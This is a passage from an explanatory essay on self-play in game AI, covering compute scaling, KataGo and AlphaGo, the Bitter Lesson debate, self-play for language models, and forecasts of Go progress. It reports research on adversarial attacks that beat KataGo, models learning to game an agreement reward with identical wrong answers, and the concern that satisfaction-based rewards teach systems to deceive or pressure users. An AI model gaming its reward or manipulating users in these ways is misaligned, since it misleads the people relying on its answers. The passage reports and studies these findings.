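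For AlphaGo Zero, the best-known source is OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, also known as "AI and Compute". It found a 300,000-fold increase in compute from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, to AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI put AlexNet at 0.0054 to 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, which puts AlphaGo Zero at about 1.4 to 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, half the estimate above. OpenAI aimed only for accuracy within a factor of two or three, so the two figures are compatible. Another published estimate is 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

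The estimates for AlphaZero differ much more. Epoch AI lists it at 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, but the method above gives about 5 × 10²² FLOP for its Go run, which had 21 million games with 800 simulations per move. That is nearly 500 times as much. The lower figure probably leaves out the self-play games, since counting only the 700,000 training steps, of 4,096 positions each, gives about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's number. Estimates for self-play programs therefore depend heavily on whether they include the computing used to produce the games.

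### Faster machines or larger budgets?

The average of one doubling every nine months hides a sharp change in pace:

| Program | Year | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Samuel's checkers program | 1959 | 4.3 × 10⁸ |
| TD-Gammon 2.1 | 1993 | 8 × 10¹³ |
| NeuroChess | 1994 | 8.6 × 10¹¹ |
| AlexNet | 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| AlphaGo Fan | 2015 | 3.8 × 10²⁰ |
| AlphaGo Lee | 2016 | 1.9 × 10²¹ |
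| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 2017 | 2.5 × 10²² |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 2017 | 3 × 10²³ |

The figures for TD-Gammon 2.1 and AlphaGo Zero are the estimates above, and the others come from Epoch AI. Training compute doubled about every 18 months from TD-Gammon 2.1 to AlexNet, then about every three months from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI found the same break in a wider set of programs, with compute doubling about every two years before 2012 and every 3.4 months afterwards.

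AlphaGo Zero also used an unusually large amount of computing for its time. Epoch AI's table lists GPT-3, the large language model OpenAI released in 2020, at 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about the same as AlphaGo Zero nearly three years earlier. A growth rate measured up to AlphaGo Zero is therefore higher than one measured up to a more typical program of 2017.

The 3.7-billion-fold growth in computing splits into a factor of about ten million from faster machines and about 360 from more machine time. In the three-day run, a search of 1,600 simulations took about 0.4 seconds, which works out to 65 trillion operations per second on each machine. That is about ten million times as fast as Tesauro's workstation appears to have run. At the same speed, the 40-day run needed about 1.3 million machine-hours, or nearly 1,400 machines running continuously, compared with about 3,600 machine-hours for TD-Gammon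 2.1.

Each of DeepMind's machines probably cost more than a workstation, so spending would have grown more than machine time did. If each cost ten times as much, spending grew about 3,600-fold, and the computing that a dollar could buy grew about a millionfold. Cheaper computing would then account for about 20 of the 32 doublings over the 24 years.

By contrast, OpenAI attributed the growth after 2012 mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. A comparison of AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero supports this. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two graphics cards. If DeepMind's self-play machines had four TPUs each, like the machine AlphaGo Zero used in matches, its 40-day run used about 20,000 times as much chip time as AlexNet, on chips about 30 times as fast. Self-play makes it easy to use many chips at once, since thousands of machines can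 play separate games without waiting for one another. OpenAI named expert iteration, the kind of training loop used in AlphaGo Zero, among the methods that had made such large runs possible.

### Computing during a match

Training compute is separate from the hardware that a program uses to play. In AlphaGo's case, the first grew while the second shrank:

| Version | Training compute (FLOP) | Match hardware | Elo rating |
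|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 3 × 10²³ | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

Modern Descartes gives about 700 GPUs for the match against Lee Sedol, but Silver and colleagues, who built the program, give 48 TPUs. Chip counts are a rough comparison because TPUs and GPUs run at different speeds. But AlphaGo Zero used only four TPUs, compared with 48 for AlphaGo Lee, so extra match hardware can't explain its lead.

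More computing during play can partly make up for less during training, and vice versa. TD-Gammon 2.1 without lookahead needs only about a million operations to choose a move. The simple linear network that Tesauro and Galperin strengthened with rollouts reached the same level with almost no training, but its five seconds on 32 processors could take up to 16 billion operations per move. Their 5,000 test games with another linear network, which took about twice as long per move, ran for about 350 hours and used up to 4 × 10¹⁵ operations, about 50 times as many as all of TD-Gammon 2.1's training. A network needs to be trained only once, but a long search must be repeated on every move, so training uses less computing overall when a program will play many games, and a program that learns by self-play plays millions.

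### How strength grew with computing in Hex

Andy Jones measured this exchange rate in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). He trained many AlphaZero-style programs on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9, varying the size of the network and the length of training. Experiments on these small boards needed little compute, and he could measure the programs against perfect play, which is known for boards of these sizes.

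On each board, strength followed a similar curve. With very little training compute, the program played no better than random. Past a certain point, each tenfold increase in compute added about 500 Elo points, until the program approached perfect play and stopped improving. On the rising part of the curve, a program with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the games.

Larger boards required more compute to reach any given level of play. Adding one row and one column multiplied the compute needed for any visible improvement by about four, and the compute needed for perfect play by about seven. Jones also found that a tenfold increase in training compute could replace about a 15-fold increase in search during play.

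Jones held the method nearly constant, so his curves show what computing alone contributes once a suitable method exists. They do not transfer directly to Go, which has different rules and a much larger board. The flat part at the beginning is probably the most relevant to the history of self-play, because a researcher with too little computing would see no progress and could easily conclude that the method didn't work. NeuroChess may be an example. Epoch AI estimates that it used only about a twentieth as much computing as TD-Gammon, and chess is harder for a neural network to learn than backgammon.

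### What better networks were worth

In DeepMind's comparison of four networks trained on the same two million games, residual layers and a combined policy and value network together added about 1,200 Elo points.

The number of operations per evaluation shows how much of this came from larger networks:

| Design | Operations per evaluation |
|---|---|
| Two older networks (AlphaGo Lee) | 9 billion |
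| One older network | 5 billion |
| Two residual networks | 32 billion |
| One residual network (AlphaGo Zero) | 16 billion |

These figures are based on the layer sizes that Silver and colleagues reported and on the assumption that a program with two networks ran both for every position. Operations per evaluation rose only about 1.7-fold from the first design to the last. Every program also had five seconds per move, so one with a slower network had to make up for examining fewer positions. The total gain of about 1,200 points therefore came mostly from the design.

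This test may understate the value of the newest design. The older networks learned from the two million games that AlphaGo Zero had already produced with that design after three days of self-play, and they might never have produced such strong games themselves. In a full self-play run, a better network also produces better games to learn from. DeepMind did not do a full run with the older design.

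### How much cheaper did the method become?

Other groups have since trained programs similar to AlphaGo Zero with far less computing, but one of the first full reproductions needed about as much chip time as DeepMind's three-day run, even with DeepMind's published description to work from. Yuandong Tian and colleagues at Facebook reported it in *ELF OpenGo* (2019). Their program trained on 2,000 GPUs for nine days to reach superhuman strength, and it won all 20 of its games against top professionals. Knowing that a method works saves researchers from searching for it, but doesn't reduce the computing needed to train a program.

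KataGo did. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, reported that it overtook ELF OpenGo's final network after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, which he counted as a 50-fold reduction in computing. He tested the main changes by removing them one at a time from a shorter run and measuring how much more computing it then needed to reach the same strength:

| Change | Saving |
|---|---|
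| Predicting the final score and the owner of each point | 1.65× |
| Layers that summarise the whole board | 1.60× |
| Inputs for Go concepts such as liberties and ladders | 1.55× |
| Searching deeply on only some of the moves | 1.37× |
| Predicting the opponent's reply as well | 1.30× |
| Removing exploration noise from the policy target | 1.25× |

Multiplied together, these give about a ninefold reduction. The rest of the 50-fold reduction came from changes that Wu did not test separately, such as starting with a small network and enlarging it during training.

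Two of these changes have a long history. In 1994, Schraudolph and colleagues trained a Go network to predict the owner of each point, which gave it more to learn from each game. AlphaGo Zero did without hand-crafted inputs such as liberties and ladders, but using them reduced the computing KataGo needed.

The cheapest result claimed so far is from 2026, when Eric Jang reported in *AutoGo* a 77 per cent win rate against the latest stable release of KataGo. He used a few kinds of high-end workstation GPU and had Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, run his experiments while he gave feedback. In an interview with Patel, he said that work that once took a whole DeepMind team and millions of dollars now took "a few thousand dollars of rented compute".

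| Program | Year | Chip time | Started from random play? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 2017 | About 440,000 TPU-hours | Yes |
| ELF OpenGo | 2019 | About 430,000 GPU-hours | Yes |
| KataGo | 2019 | About 12,000 GPU-hours | Yes |
| AutoGo | 2026 | About 3,000 GPU-hours | Unclear |

The figure for AlphaGo Zero again assumes four TPUs per machine. AutoGo's figure is preliminary and harder to interpret than the others. AutoGo used a quarter of KataGo's hours, but its GPUs were several years newer, so the number of operations did not necessarily fall by the same proportion. If AutoGo also learned from another program's games, the hours don't include the computing that produced them. The 77 per cent win rate comes from 104 games, which puts the true rate between about 69 and 85 per cent under those test conditions.

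Jang also credited AI coding tools for the low cost, but those save labour rather than computing. Modern Descartes recalled that reproducing AlphaGo Zero took a surprising amount of work on monitoring and inspection tools, because small bugs in the scoring of endgames, the search or the random noise could spoil the training. An estimate in FLOP excludes this labour, as well as failed experiments and trial runs, including the preliminary run that DeepMind used to tune AlphaGo Zero's search.

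### Grace's estimate for earlier programs

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a 2013 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Katja Grace tried to separate the effect of faster hardware from that of better methods. Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, and Go programs about one stone a year for three decades. Grace estimated how much stronger a program became when it ran on faster hardware, then compared that with the total improvement. Hardware seemed to account for about half of the improvement in both games, though she described the chess estimates as very noisy.

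Her study covers the years before deep learning in Go, when programs used most of their computing during play. The result also depends on which program runs on the faster hardware. GNU Go consisted largely of rules that its developers wrote and tuned by hand. Modern Descartes places it at about the 25th percentile of casual players, and a computer ten times as fast would mostly have applied the same rules sooner. Programs with Monte Carlo tree search reached the 90th percentile and could use extra speed to run more simulations. Measuring the value of hardware with a tree search program therefore attributes to hardware some of the gain that came from inventing tree search.

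### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a well-known essay, Sutton argued more broadly that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge, and by a large margin. He wrote that researchers keep adding knowledge because it helps in the short term and is satisfying, but that the improvement levels off and the breakthrough comes from scaling up search and learning. Go was one of his main examples, along with chess, speech recognition and computer vision.

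AlphaGo Zero fits this argument well. It used fewer inputs based on Go knowledge than AlphaGo Lee and no human games, and it was far stronger. KataGo used knowledge of Go to reduce the compute needed for training, but a fixed saving of this size doesn't refute Sutton's claim, which is about the long run. Wu's two Go-specific changes, the inputs and the prediction of the score and ownership, together reduced the compute needed by a factor of only about 2.6. When training compute was doubling every 3.4 months, a laboratory could make up that difference in less than five months.

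The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that these systems still relied on human ingenuity, though in a different place. Convolutional networks, for example, work well on images because people designed them to recognise a pattern wherever it appears. AlphaGo Zero's network used the same design, which suits the grid of a Go board. Brooks also pointed out that ever larger training runs use a great deal of energy and that chips were improving more slowly, so researchers could not rely on computing to keep getting cheaper.

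The evidence from Go supports part of Brooks's argument. People devised the network's design, which added about 1,200 Elo points while requiring less than twice the operations per evaluation. However, residual layers came from image recognition and contain no knowledge of Go, and Sutton never argued against inventing better general methods. Brooks and Sutton disagree most clearly about convolution, which assumes something about the structure of the problem, though something much broader than a rule about ladders.

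Modern Descartes accepts the lesson but questions how to apply it. Developers of hand-written Go programs presumably knew that Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, had won largely through fast search, yet they kept writing such programs for years. The essay blames careers and institutions built around the older approach. It also warns against starting with large-scale reinforcement learning. DeepMind first built a search guided by networks that had learned from people, improved each part over several versions, and only then ran the whole loop from random play. AlphaGo Zero's success shows that the final program didn't need human games, but not that DeepMind could have developed it without first building the versions that used them.

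### Why a clean split is impossible

Suppose that an old method and a new one each run with a small and a large amount of computing. The following ratings are invented:

| | Small computer | Large computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 0 | 500 |
| New method | 0 | 2,000 |

The total gain is 2,000 points. If the new method comes first, it gains nothing on the small computer, and computing appears to explain all 2,000 points. If the large computer comes first, it gains 500 points with the old method, and the new method appears to explain the other 1,500. Both calculations are correct. Those 1,500 points appear only when the new method and the large computer are combined, so there is no factual answer to which of them caused that part of the gain.

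Self-play in Go comes close to this case. One move in AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run took 1,600 evaluations, or about 5 × 10¹³ operations. TD-Gammon 2.1's entire training used less computation than two such moves. A researcher in 1993 could have used a smaller network and a smaller board, as Anthony and colleagues later did with 9×9 Hex. But they estimated that their training used about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as AlphaGo Zero's, or 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. That would have taken about 30 years at full speed on Tesauro and Galperin's 32-processor machine. Even with KataGo's 50-fold reduction in computation, training a superhuman program for the full Go board would have taken thousands of years on that machine.

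More computing would also have improved the old methods, though probably much less. MoGo gained about 100 Elo points on a 13×13 board each time its computing power doubled. Crazy Stone was rated 1,929 in DeepMind's tests, 3,256 points below AlphaGo Zero. Closing that gap at MoGo's rate would take about 33 doublings, or several billion times as much computing per move. The actual number would probably be higher, since Grace found that each doubling of hardware in Go added less than the one before.

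Even over the short step from AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Zero, the separate estimates for compute and network design add up to more than the actual gain. Training compute rose about 160-fold, which would be worth about 1,100 Elo points at the rate Jones found in Hex. The network design was worth about 1,200 points in DeepMind's test. The total is about 2,300 points, but the actual gain was 1,446, which also includes the effects of a different search and of training without human games. The rate from Hex may not hold for Go, and AlphaGo Zero lost some strength by playing on a twelfth as many TPUs. The gains may also overlap, because a better network and a longer training run can correct some of the same mistakes.

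## Where does self-play fail, and how far does it reach beyond board games?

A program that learns from its own games trains only on the positions that occur in those games. If neither side ever reaches a certain type of position, training doesn't correct any errors in how the program evaluates it, and a high rating against similar programs doesn't reveal those errors.

TD-Gammon's network, for example, never practised doubling, and the program lost 32 points through one doubling error in 1998. Lack of practice can't explain the minor technical errors that Robertie noticed in its endgames, because every training game had an ending. Tesauro expected one more ply of lookahead to eliminate many of these errors, and Woolsey thought that people did better in such positions by calculating, so the errors probably came from judging positions with too little search.

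AlphaGo Zero was slow to learn ladders, which people learn early. Silver and colleagues did not test why. One likely reason is that a ladder is a chase that can cross the whole board, so a single stone on the far side can decide whether it works, while each layer of the network combines only neighbouring points. AlphaGo Zero overcame this weakness with more self-play, but Wu's program KataGo still had a much worse one after more than 15,000 GPU-days of training.

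### Beating a superhuman Go program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo. There were reasons to expect this to fail. Idealised forms of self-play lead to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing only its own. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, no opponent can exploit such a strategy. Real self-play falls short of this ideal, but it should at least fix weaknesses that are easy to find.

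The attack used a variant of AlphaZero's training, which Wang and colleagues called victim-play:

- The adversary started from random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves.
- During its search, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the weights.
- It first faced an early version of KataGo, then stronger versions and deeper search as its win rate rose.

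The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, after 0.13 per cent as much training. It staked out one corner and scattered a few stones in KataGo's territory. KataGo then passed too early, and the adversary passed as well, which ended the game. Human players would normally agree to remove the scattered stones as dead, but under the computer scoring rules they stopped KataGo's territory from counting. These wins are weak evidence about Go skill, and a simple rule against early passing stopped the attack completely.

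With that rule in place, Wang and colleagues trained a second adversary, using about 14 per cent of KataGo's training compute. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. It also worked against the ordinary version of KataGo without the passing rule:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|
| None | 100% of 1,000 games |
| 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 games |
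| 1 million | 82% of 50 games |
| 10 million | 72% of 50 games |

Search helped KataGo, but not enough to make it safe. With 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, and ten million simulations take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. It typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring of stones.

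The adversary itself loses to amateurs. Its strategy is simple enough that Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the game records. Without computer help, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, including one after giving the bot nine extra stones. Others have since beaten ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and other strong Go programs in the same way.

### Three attempts at a defence

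From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original adversary lost all 50 test games against a version from May 2023 that used only 32 simulations per move. After further training, however, a revised adversary won 47 per cent of games against the same network at 4,096 simulations per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. One was an arms race of nine rounds, in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and a new adversary then trained against KataGo. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. They trained new adversaries against each:

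| Defence | Simulations per move | New adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81 per cent of games against the arms-race version won only 4 per cent when that version used 4,096 simulations. But another adversary, trained with about a quarter of the compute used to train the defender, won 42 per cent even when the defender used 65,536 simulations.

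Most of the successful attacks still involved a ring. People find the variations similar and about equally easy to stop, but KataGo's defence against one did not reliably work against the next. Missing experience is therefore only part of the explanation, because the later networks had practised against rings and still failed to learn a general rule for them.

The vision transformer result makes it unlikely that convolution alone caused the weakness. Tseng and colleagues considered self-play a likely remaining cause, since an opponent with the same blind spot is unlikely to exploit it. This is plausible, but they also allowed that the cause might be deep learning more generally. A comparison with an equally strong Go program trained without self-play would help separate the two explanations, but they did not have such a program.

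### What the method depends on

In backgammon, chess and Go, self-play has three advantages that other tasks may lack:

- **A cheap, exact simulator.** The program can play millions of games and know precisely what each move does.
- **A clear result.** The rules determine who won, however badly both sides played.
- **Two players with opposed interests.** A strategy that holds up against the best possible opponent also holds up against everyone else.

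Tesauro warned in 1995 that robot control and financial trading may lack "the important advantage one has in games of being able to simulate" everything. A robot has to learn how its motor commands move its body, while a backgammon program picks the next position from a list. He recommended starting with tasks that a computer could mostly simulate, such as some forms of robot navigation.

The third advantage is that in a two-player game with opposed interests, an equilibrium strategy doesn't depend on sharing a convention with the opponent. This advantage is missing when two copies of a program learn to drive towards each other on a narrow road. If both always keep left, they never crash, so self-play gives neither a reason to change, but their solution fails when they meet people who keep right.

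### Poker, StarCraft II and Diplomacy

Poker players also have opposed interests, but they can't see all the cards. A position therefore has no fixed value, because a bluff works better for a player who rarely bluffs. Successful poker programs still used self-play, but with a different learning rule called counterfactual regret minimisation. For each decision, the program estimates how much better or worse each action would have done than its current strategy, and adds up these differences, called regrets, over many games. It then chooses among the actions with positive totals, with probabilities proportional to those totals. If folding, calling and raising have totals of −2, 1 and 3, it calls a quarter of the time and raises the rest of the time.

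The strategy can keep changing, as it would in rock-paper-scissors, but with two players its average over all the games approaches a Nash equilibrium. Wang and colleagues note that this method has beaten professional poker players but is hard to scale to very large games. A related approach can handle Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and a game tree 10¹⁷⁵ times as large as Go's.

StarCraft II is a video game in which players command armies in real time and see only part of the map. Many strategies beat one opponent and lose to another, so a program that trains only against its latest version can keep cycling through the same strategies. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) counts play against past versions as self-play too, and AlphaGo Fan had already been trained this way to keep it from becoming too specialised. DeepMind's AlphaStar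 went further in 2019. It first imitated human games, then trained in a league that included programs trained only to exploit weaknesses in the others. It reached Grandmaster level, the top league for human players. Wang and colleagues suggest that such leagues may be more robust than ordinary self-play but require more computation.

Diplomacy has seven players rather than two opponents, and they need allies to make progress as they compete for control of Europe. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin and colleagues trained a program entirely by self-play on a version without negotiation. It learned a strategy that was incompatible with those of programs trained on human games. The researchers concluded that self-play alone might not be enough for superhuman play in Diplomacy.

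Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) note in *SPIRAL* that Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022, reached human-level play in Diplomacy, including negotiation, by pairing a language model with a separate planning algorithm. Cicero also learned from human games, which kept its plans close to what people would expect. Human data therefore supplied the conventions of the people Cicero had to work with, whereas in Go it had provided a head start.

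### Self-play for language models

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text from a very large collection of human writing. To train one through self-play, researchers need a game and a way to decide the result. In SPIRAL, Liu and colleagues used ordinary games. One model played both sides of tic-tac-toe, a tiny version of poker and a simple negotiation game, writing out its reasoning before each move. The rules decided the winner, and training made the model more likely to produce the text that led to wins.

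Some games are easier to win from one side, so SPIRAL subtracted the running average for that game and side from each result. DeepMind had similarly subtracted the value network's prediction when training AlphaGo Fan's policy. Without SPIRAL's correction, its language model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing. Training on games with the correction improved the model's scores on mathematics and general reasoning tests that it had not trained on.

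Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a model invent programming puzzles and then solve them. The puzzles ask for the output of a program, an input that gives a certain output, or a program that fits some examples. Python, the programming language, runs the code and checks the answers. The role that invents puzzles, the proposer, earns

reward = 0 if the solver always or never succeeds, and otherwise 1 − the solver's success rate

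A puzzle solved in two of eight attempts gets a reward of 0.75. The formula gives the highest reward to puzzles that the solver can only just solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

The two projects reported these average scores, on different sets of tests:

| Starting model | Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | SPIRAL | 34.0 | 44.5 |
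| Qwen3-8B-Base | SPIRAL | 39.5 | 49.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | SPIRAL | 23.9 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | SPIRAL | 60.4 | 61.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B Coder | Absolute Zero | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Coder | Absolute Zero | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B Coder | Absolute Zero | 40.1 | 53.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Absolute Zero | 16.0 | 19.2 |

In SPIRAL, only base models, which had little training beyond predicting text, made large gains. The two models that had already learned to follow instructions or reason gained at most two points. Some of the improvement may therefore come from bringing out abilities the models already had. But the opponent still mattered. Training against random play failed, and training against a fixed model levelled off once the learner could exploit it, as Schraudolph and colleagues had seen in Go in 1994.

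The name "Absolute Zero" is also a little misleading. The system trained without human-written puzzles, but its networks had already learned from vast amounts of human text and code, so it started much closer to AlphaGo Fan than to AlphaGo Zero. The 7B Coder model scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on human-written problems, but several of the mathematics tests have only 30 or 40 questions, so a lead that small could be chance. The model's ten-point gain over its starting level is more convincing. Zhao and colleagues also reported that a version based on Llama occasionally produced "concerning chains of thought", and they called for work on safety during this kind of training.

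Newer projects use other ways to judge success. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), a model plants bugs in real software and learns to repair them. This worked better than training only on repairs of bugs from earlier rounds, which suggests that a changing supply of problems helps. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) has a model write an optimisation problem in words, along with code that calls solver software. In its other role, the model sees only the words and must reconstruct the code.

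Mathematical proof is another natural candidate for self-play, because a computer can check a formal proof exactly. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) shows that a system that invents and proves theorems can expand its set of proved theorems exponentially, if the theorems are well enough connected. But checking a proof doesn't establish whether the theorem is interesting, and in practice such systems tend to invent artificially complicated theorems. Chen and Li proposed a measure of diversity to counter this.

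### What happens without a reliable judge?

In systems like Absolute Zero, Python rejects faulty puzzles before training and checks the solver's answers. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separated these two jobs in *Survive or Collapse*. They trained models to predict program output, with and without a gate that admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. They also replaced the check on answers with a reward for agreement among the model's 16 attempts. The untrained model got about 14 per cent right.

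| Solver's reward | Correct with gate | Correct without gate |
|---|---|---|
| Python checks the answer | 71% | 0.2–0.6% |
| The model's answers agree | 67% | 0.2–0.7% |

Sixteen identical wrong answers earn the full agreement reward, and without the gate the model learned to produce them. Samuel noticed the same flaw in his checkers program, whose scores could agree with one another and still be useless. The models rewarded for correct answers failed because their training filled up with programs whose output varied from run to run, so there was often no right answer to learn.

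Pu and colleagues concluded that no reward they tested was enough without the gate, but their second experiment limits that claim. It used a small artificial language in which every valid program has one definite output. Without a gate, models rewarded for correct answers stayed near their starting level, while those rewarded for agreement still got worse. The essential requirement seems to be a definite answer, which the gate enforces in Python and the artificial language guarantees by itself.

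When the gate let through 5 per cent of the faulty programs, the gap between the agreement reward and actual accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44. This small leak was hard to notice because test scores held up until the leak was much larger. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) treats collapse as the default when either the gate or the reward fails, but it relies on a single study for this, so the claim needs confirmation in other settings.

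Other papers report similar trouble, especially in R-Zero, where a model writes reasoning problems in words and treats its own majority answer as correct. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) reports that proposer-and-solver systems improve quickly at first, then become unstable as the problems turn trivial or unsolvable. *R-Diverse* (2026) adds that new problems can look varied while repeating earlier ones or testing the same skill in different words. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) finds that R-Zero's problems stagnate early, and suggests the cause is that ordinary language has no equivalent of the game rules that check a move.

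### The "Era of Experience"

Silver and Sutton proposed a way beyond these closed problems in their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argued that systems that imitate people will run short of useful human data, and that future systems will learn mainly by acting in the world over long periods. Rewards would come from measurable effects, such as a user's heart rate or exam results. They acknowledged that earlier self-play programs had not moved from simulations with exact rewards to open-ended problems.

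AlphaProof, a DeepMind system, started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more. This is good evidence that learning from experience can go far beyond the human examples it starts from. But AlphaProof had an exact proof checker, so its success doesn't show that the approach will work where results are slow, expensive or disputed.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that the essay did not solve a serious problem with the rewards. If a system earns reward when its user reports being satisfied, it may learn to deceive or pressure the user. He was worried partly because he accepted that such learning could become powerful. After interviewing Sutton, Patel objected to the sharp contrast between imitation and experience. He argued that imitation can give reinforcement learning a useful starting point, and noted that AlphaGo became superhuman even though it began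 with human games.

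## What does this history say about the pace of AI progress?

People draw opposite lessons from AlphaGo. Some see continuous progress. They argue that self-play, learned value functions and rollouts had all been published by 1996, that only computing power was missing, and that anyone who followed the trends could have predicted the result. Others see a jump that surprised even the experts, and conclude that AI could leap ahead in other fields with as little warning. Readers can check both accounts against dated forecasts and match results.

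### What did people forecast?

The best-known forecast came from Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone. After a match in March 2014, a reporter for *Wired* asked him when a machine would win without a handicap, and he answered, "I think maybe ten years" (reprinted on the blog Infoproc, 2014). As a warning about such predictions, the reporter added that Deep Blue's chief engineer, Feng-Hsiung Hsu, had said much the same in 2007.

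Just before the match against Lee Sedol, the policy researcher Miles Brundage collected some less pessimistic forecasts. With Brundage's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016) included, the record looks like this:

| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng-Hsiung Hsu | 2007 | About ten years | 2017 |
| Hiroshi Yamashita, Go programmer | 2011 | Four years, from the trend in strength | 2015 |
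| Rémi Coulom | 2014 | "Maybe ten years" | 2024 |
| Michael Bowling, poker researcher | 2015 | Five years at most | By 2020 |

AlphaGo beat Lee in March 2016. Hsu's and Yamashita's predictions were each about a year off, Bowling's was right, and only Coulom's missed by a wide margin.

This sample is too small to show what experts in general believed. Brundage was arguing that the result was less sudden than the press had claimed, so he had a reason to look for forecasts that came true. He knew of no rigorous survey. He also thought that if Yamashita had repeated his calculation in early 2015, he would probably have chosen a later date, because progress had slowed. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus were surprised by the news of the Fan Hui match, and raised their estimate of the chance of a program beating a professional from 30 per cent to 90 per cent.

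Some of the uncertainty was about money. According to Brundage, experts at a game AI meeting about a year earlier had generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress in Go. A reasonable forecast based on the work of one or two programmers could therefore fail once a company assigned 15 to 20 people to the problem.

### How strong were Go programs each year?

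Computer-go.info lists public matches between people and leading programs. A companion page, *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, puts the results on one scale. It counts an amateur grade as one stone, a professional grade as a third of a stone, and a handicap of n stones as n − ½. A 9-dan professional is rated 9 dan on the amateur scale, so a program that beats one after receiving four handicap stones has played at about 9 − 3.5 = 5.5 dan.

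| Date | Program | Opponent | Extra stones | Result for the program | Level implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Handtalk | Three young amateurs, about 6 dan | 11 | Won 2 of 3 | 6 kyu |
| 2008 | MoGo | Kim Myungwan, professional 8 dan | 9 | Won | 1 kyu |
| 2010 | Zen | Aoba Kaori, professional 4 dan | 6 | Won | 2 dan |
| March 2012 | Zen | Takemiya Masaki, professional 9 dan | 4 | Won | 5.5 dan |
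| March 2014 | Crazy Stone | Yoda Norimoto, professional 9 dan | 4 | Won | 5.5 dan |
| March 2015 | Crazy Stone | Cho Chikun, professional 9 dan | 3 | Lost | Below 6.5 dan |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo Fan | Fan Hui, professional 2 dan | None | Won 5–0 | Above 6.5 dan |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo Lee | Lee Sedol, professional 9 dan | None | Won 4–1 | 9 dan or more |

Go programs gained about 0.7 stones a year from 1997 to 2012, a little below the one stone a year that Grace had found in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*. They then stopped gaining on top professionals for three years. During this plateau, Coulom forecast that the remaining 3.5 stones would take ten years, or about a third of a stone a year. That was pessimistic compared with the long-run trend but optimistic compared with the results of the previous two years.

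Starting from 2012 leads to a different conclusion. A program at 5.5 dan in March 2012 that gained a stone a year would have reached 9 dan in September 2015, six months before AlphaGo beat Lee. AlphaGo's win therefore came close to the date expected from the old trend, but most of the progress came in the last year. In November 2015, a month after AlphaGo's unannounced match against Fan Hui, the program DolBaram lost to a 7-dan professional with four extra stones, lost again with five, and won with six.

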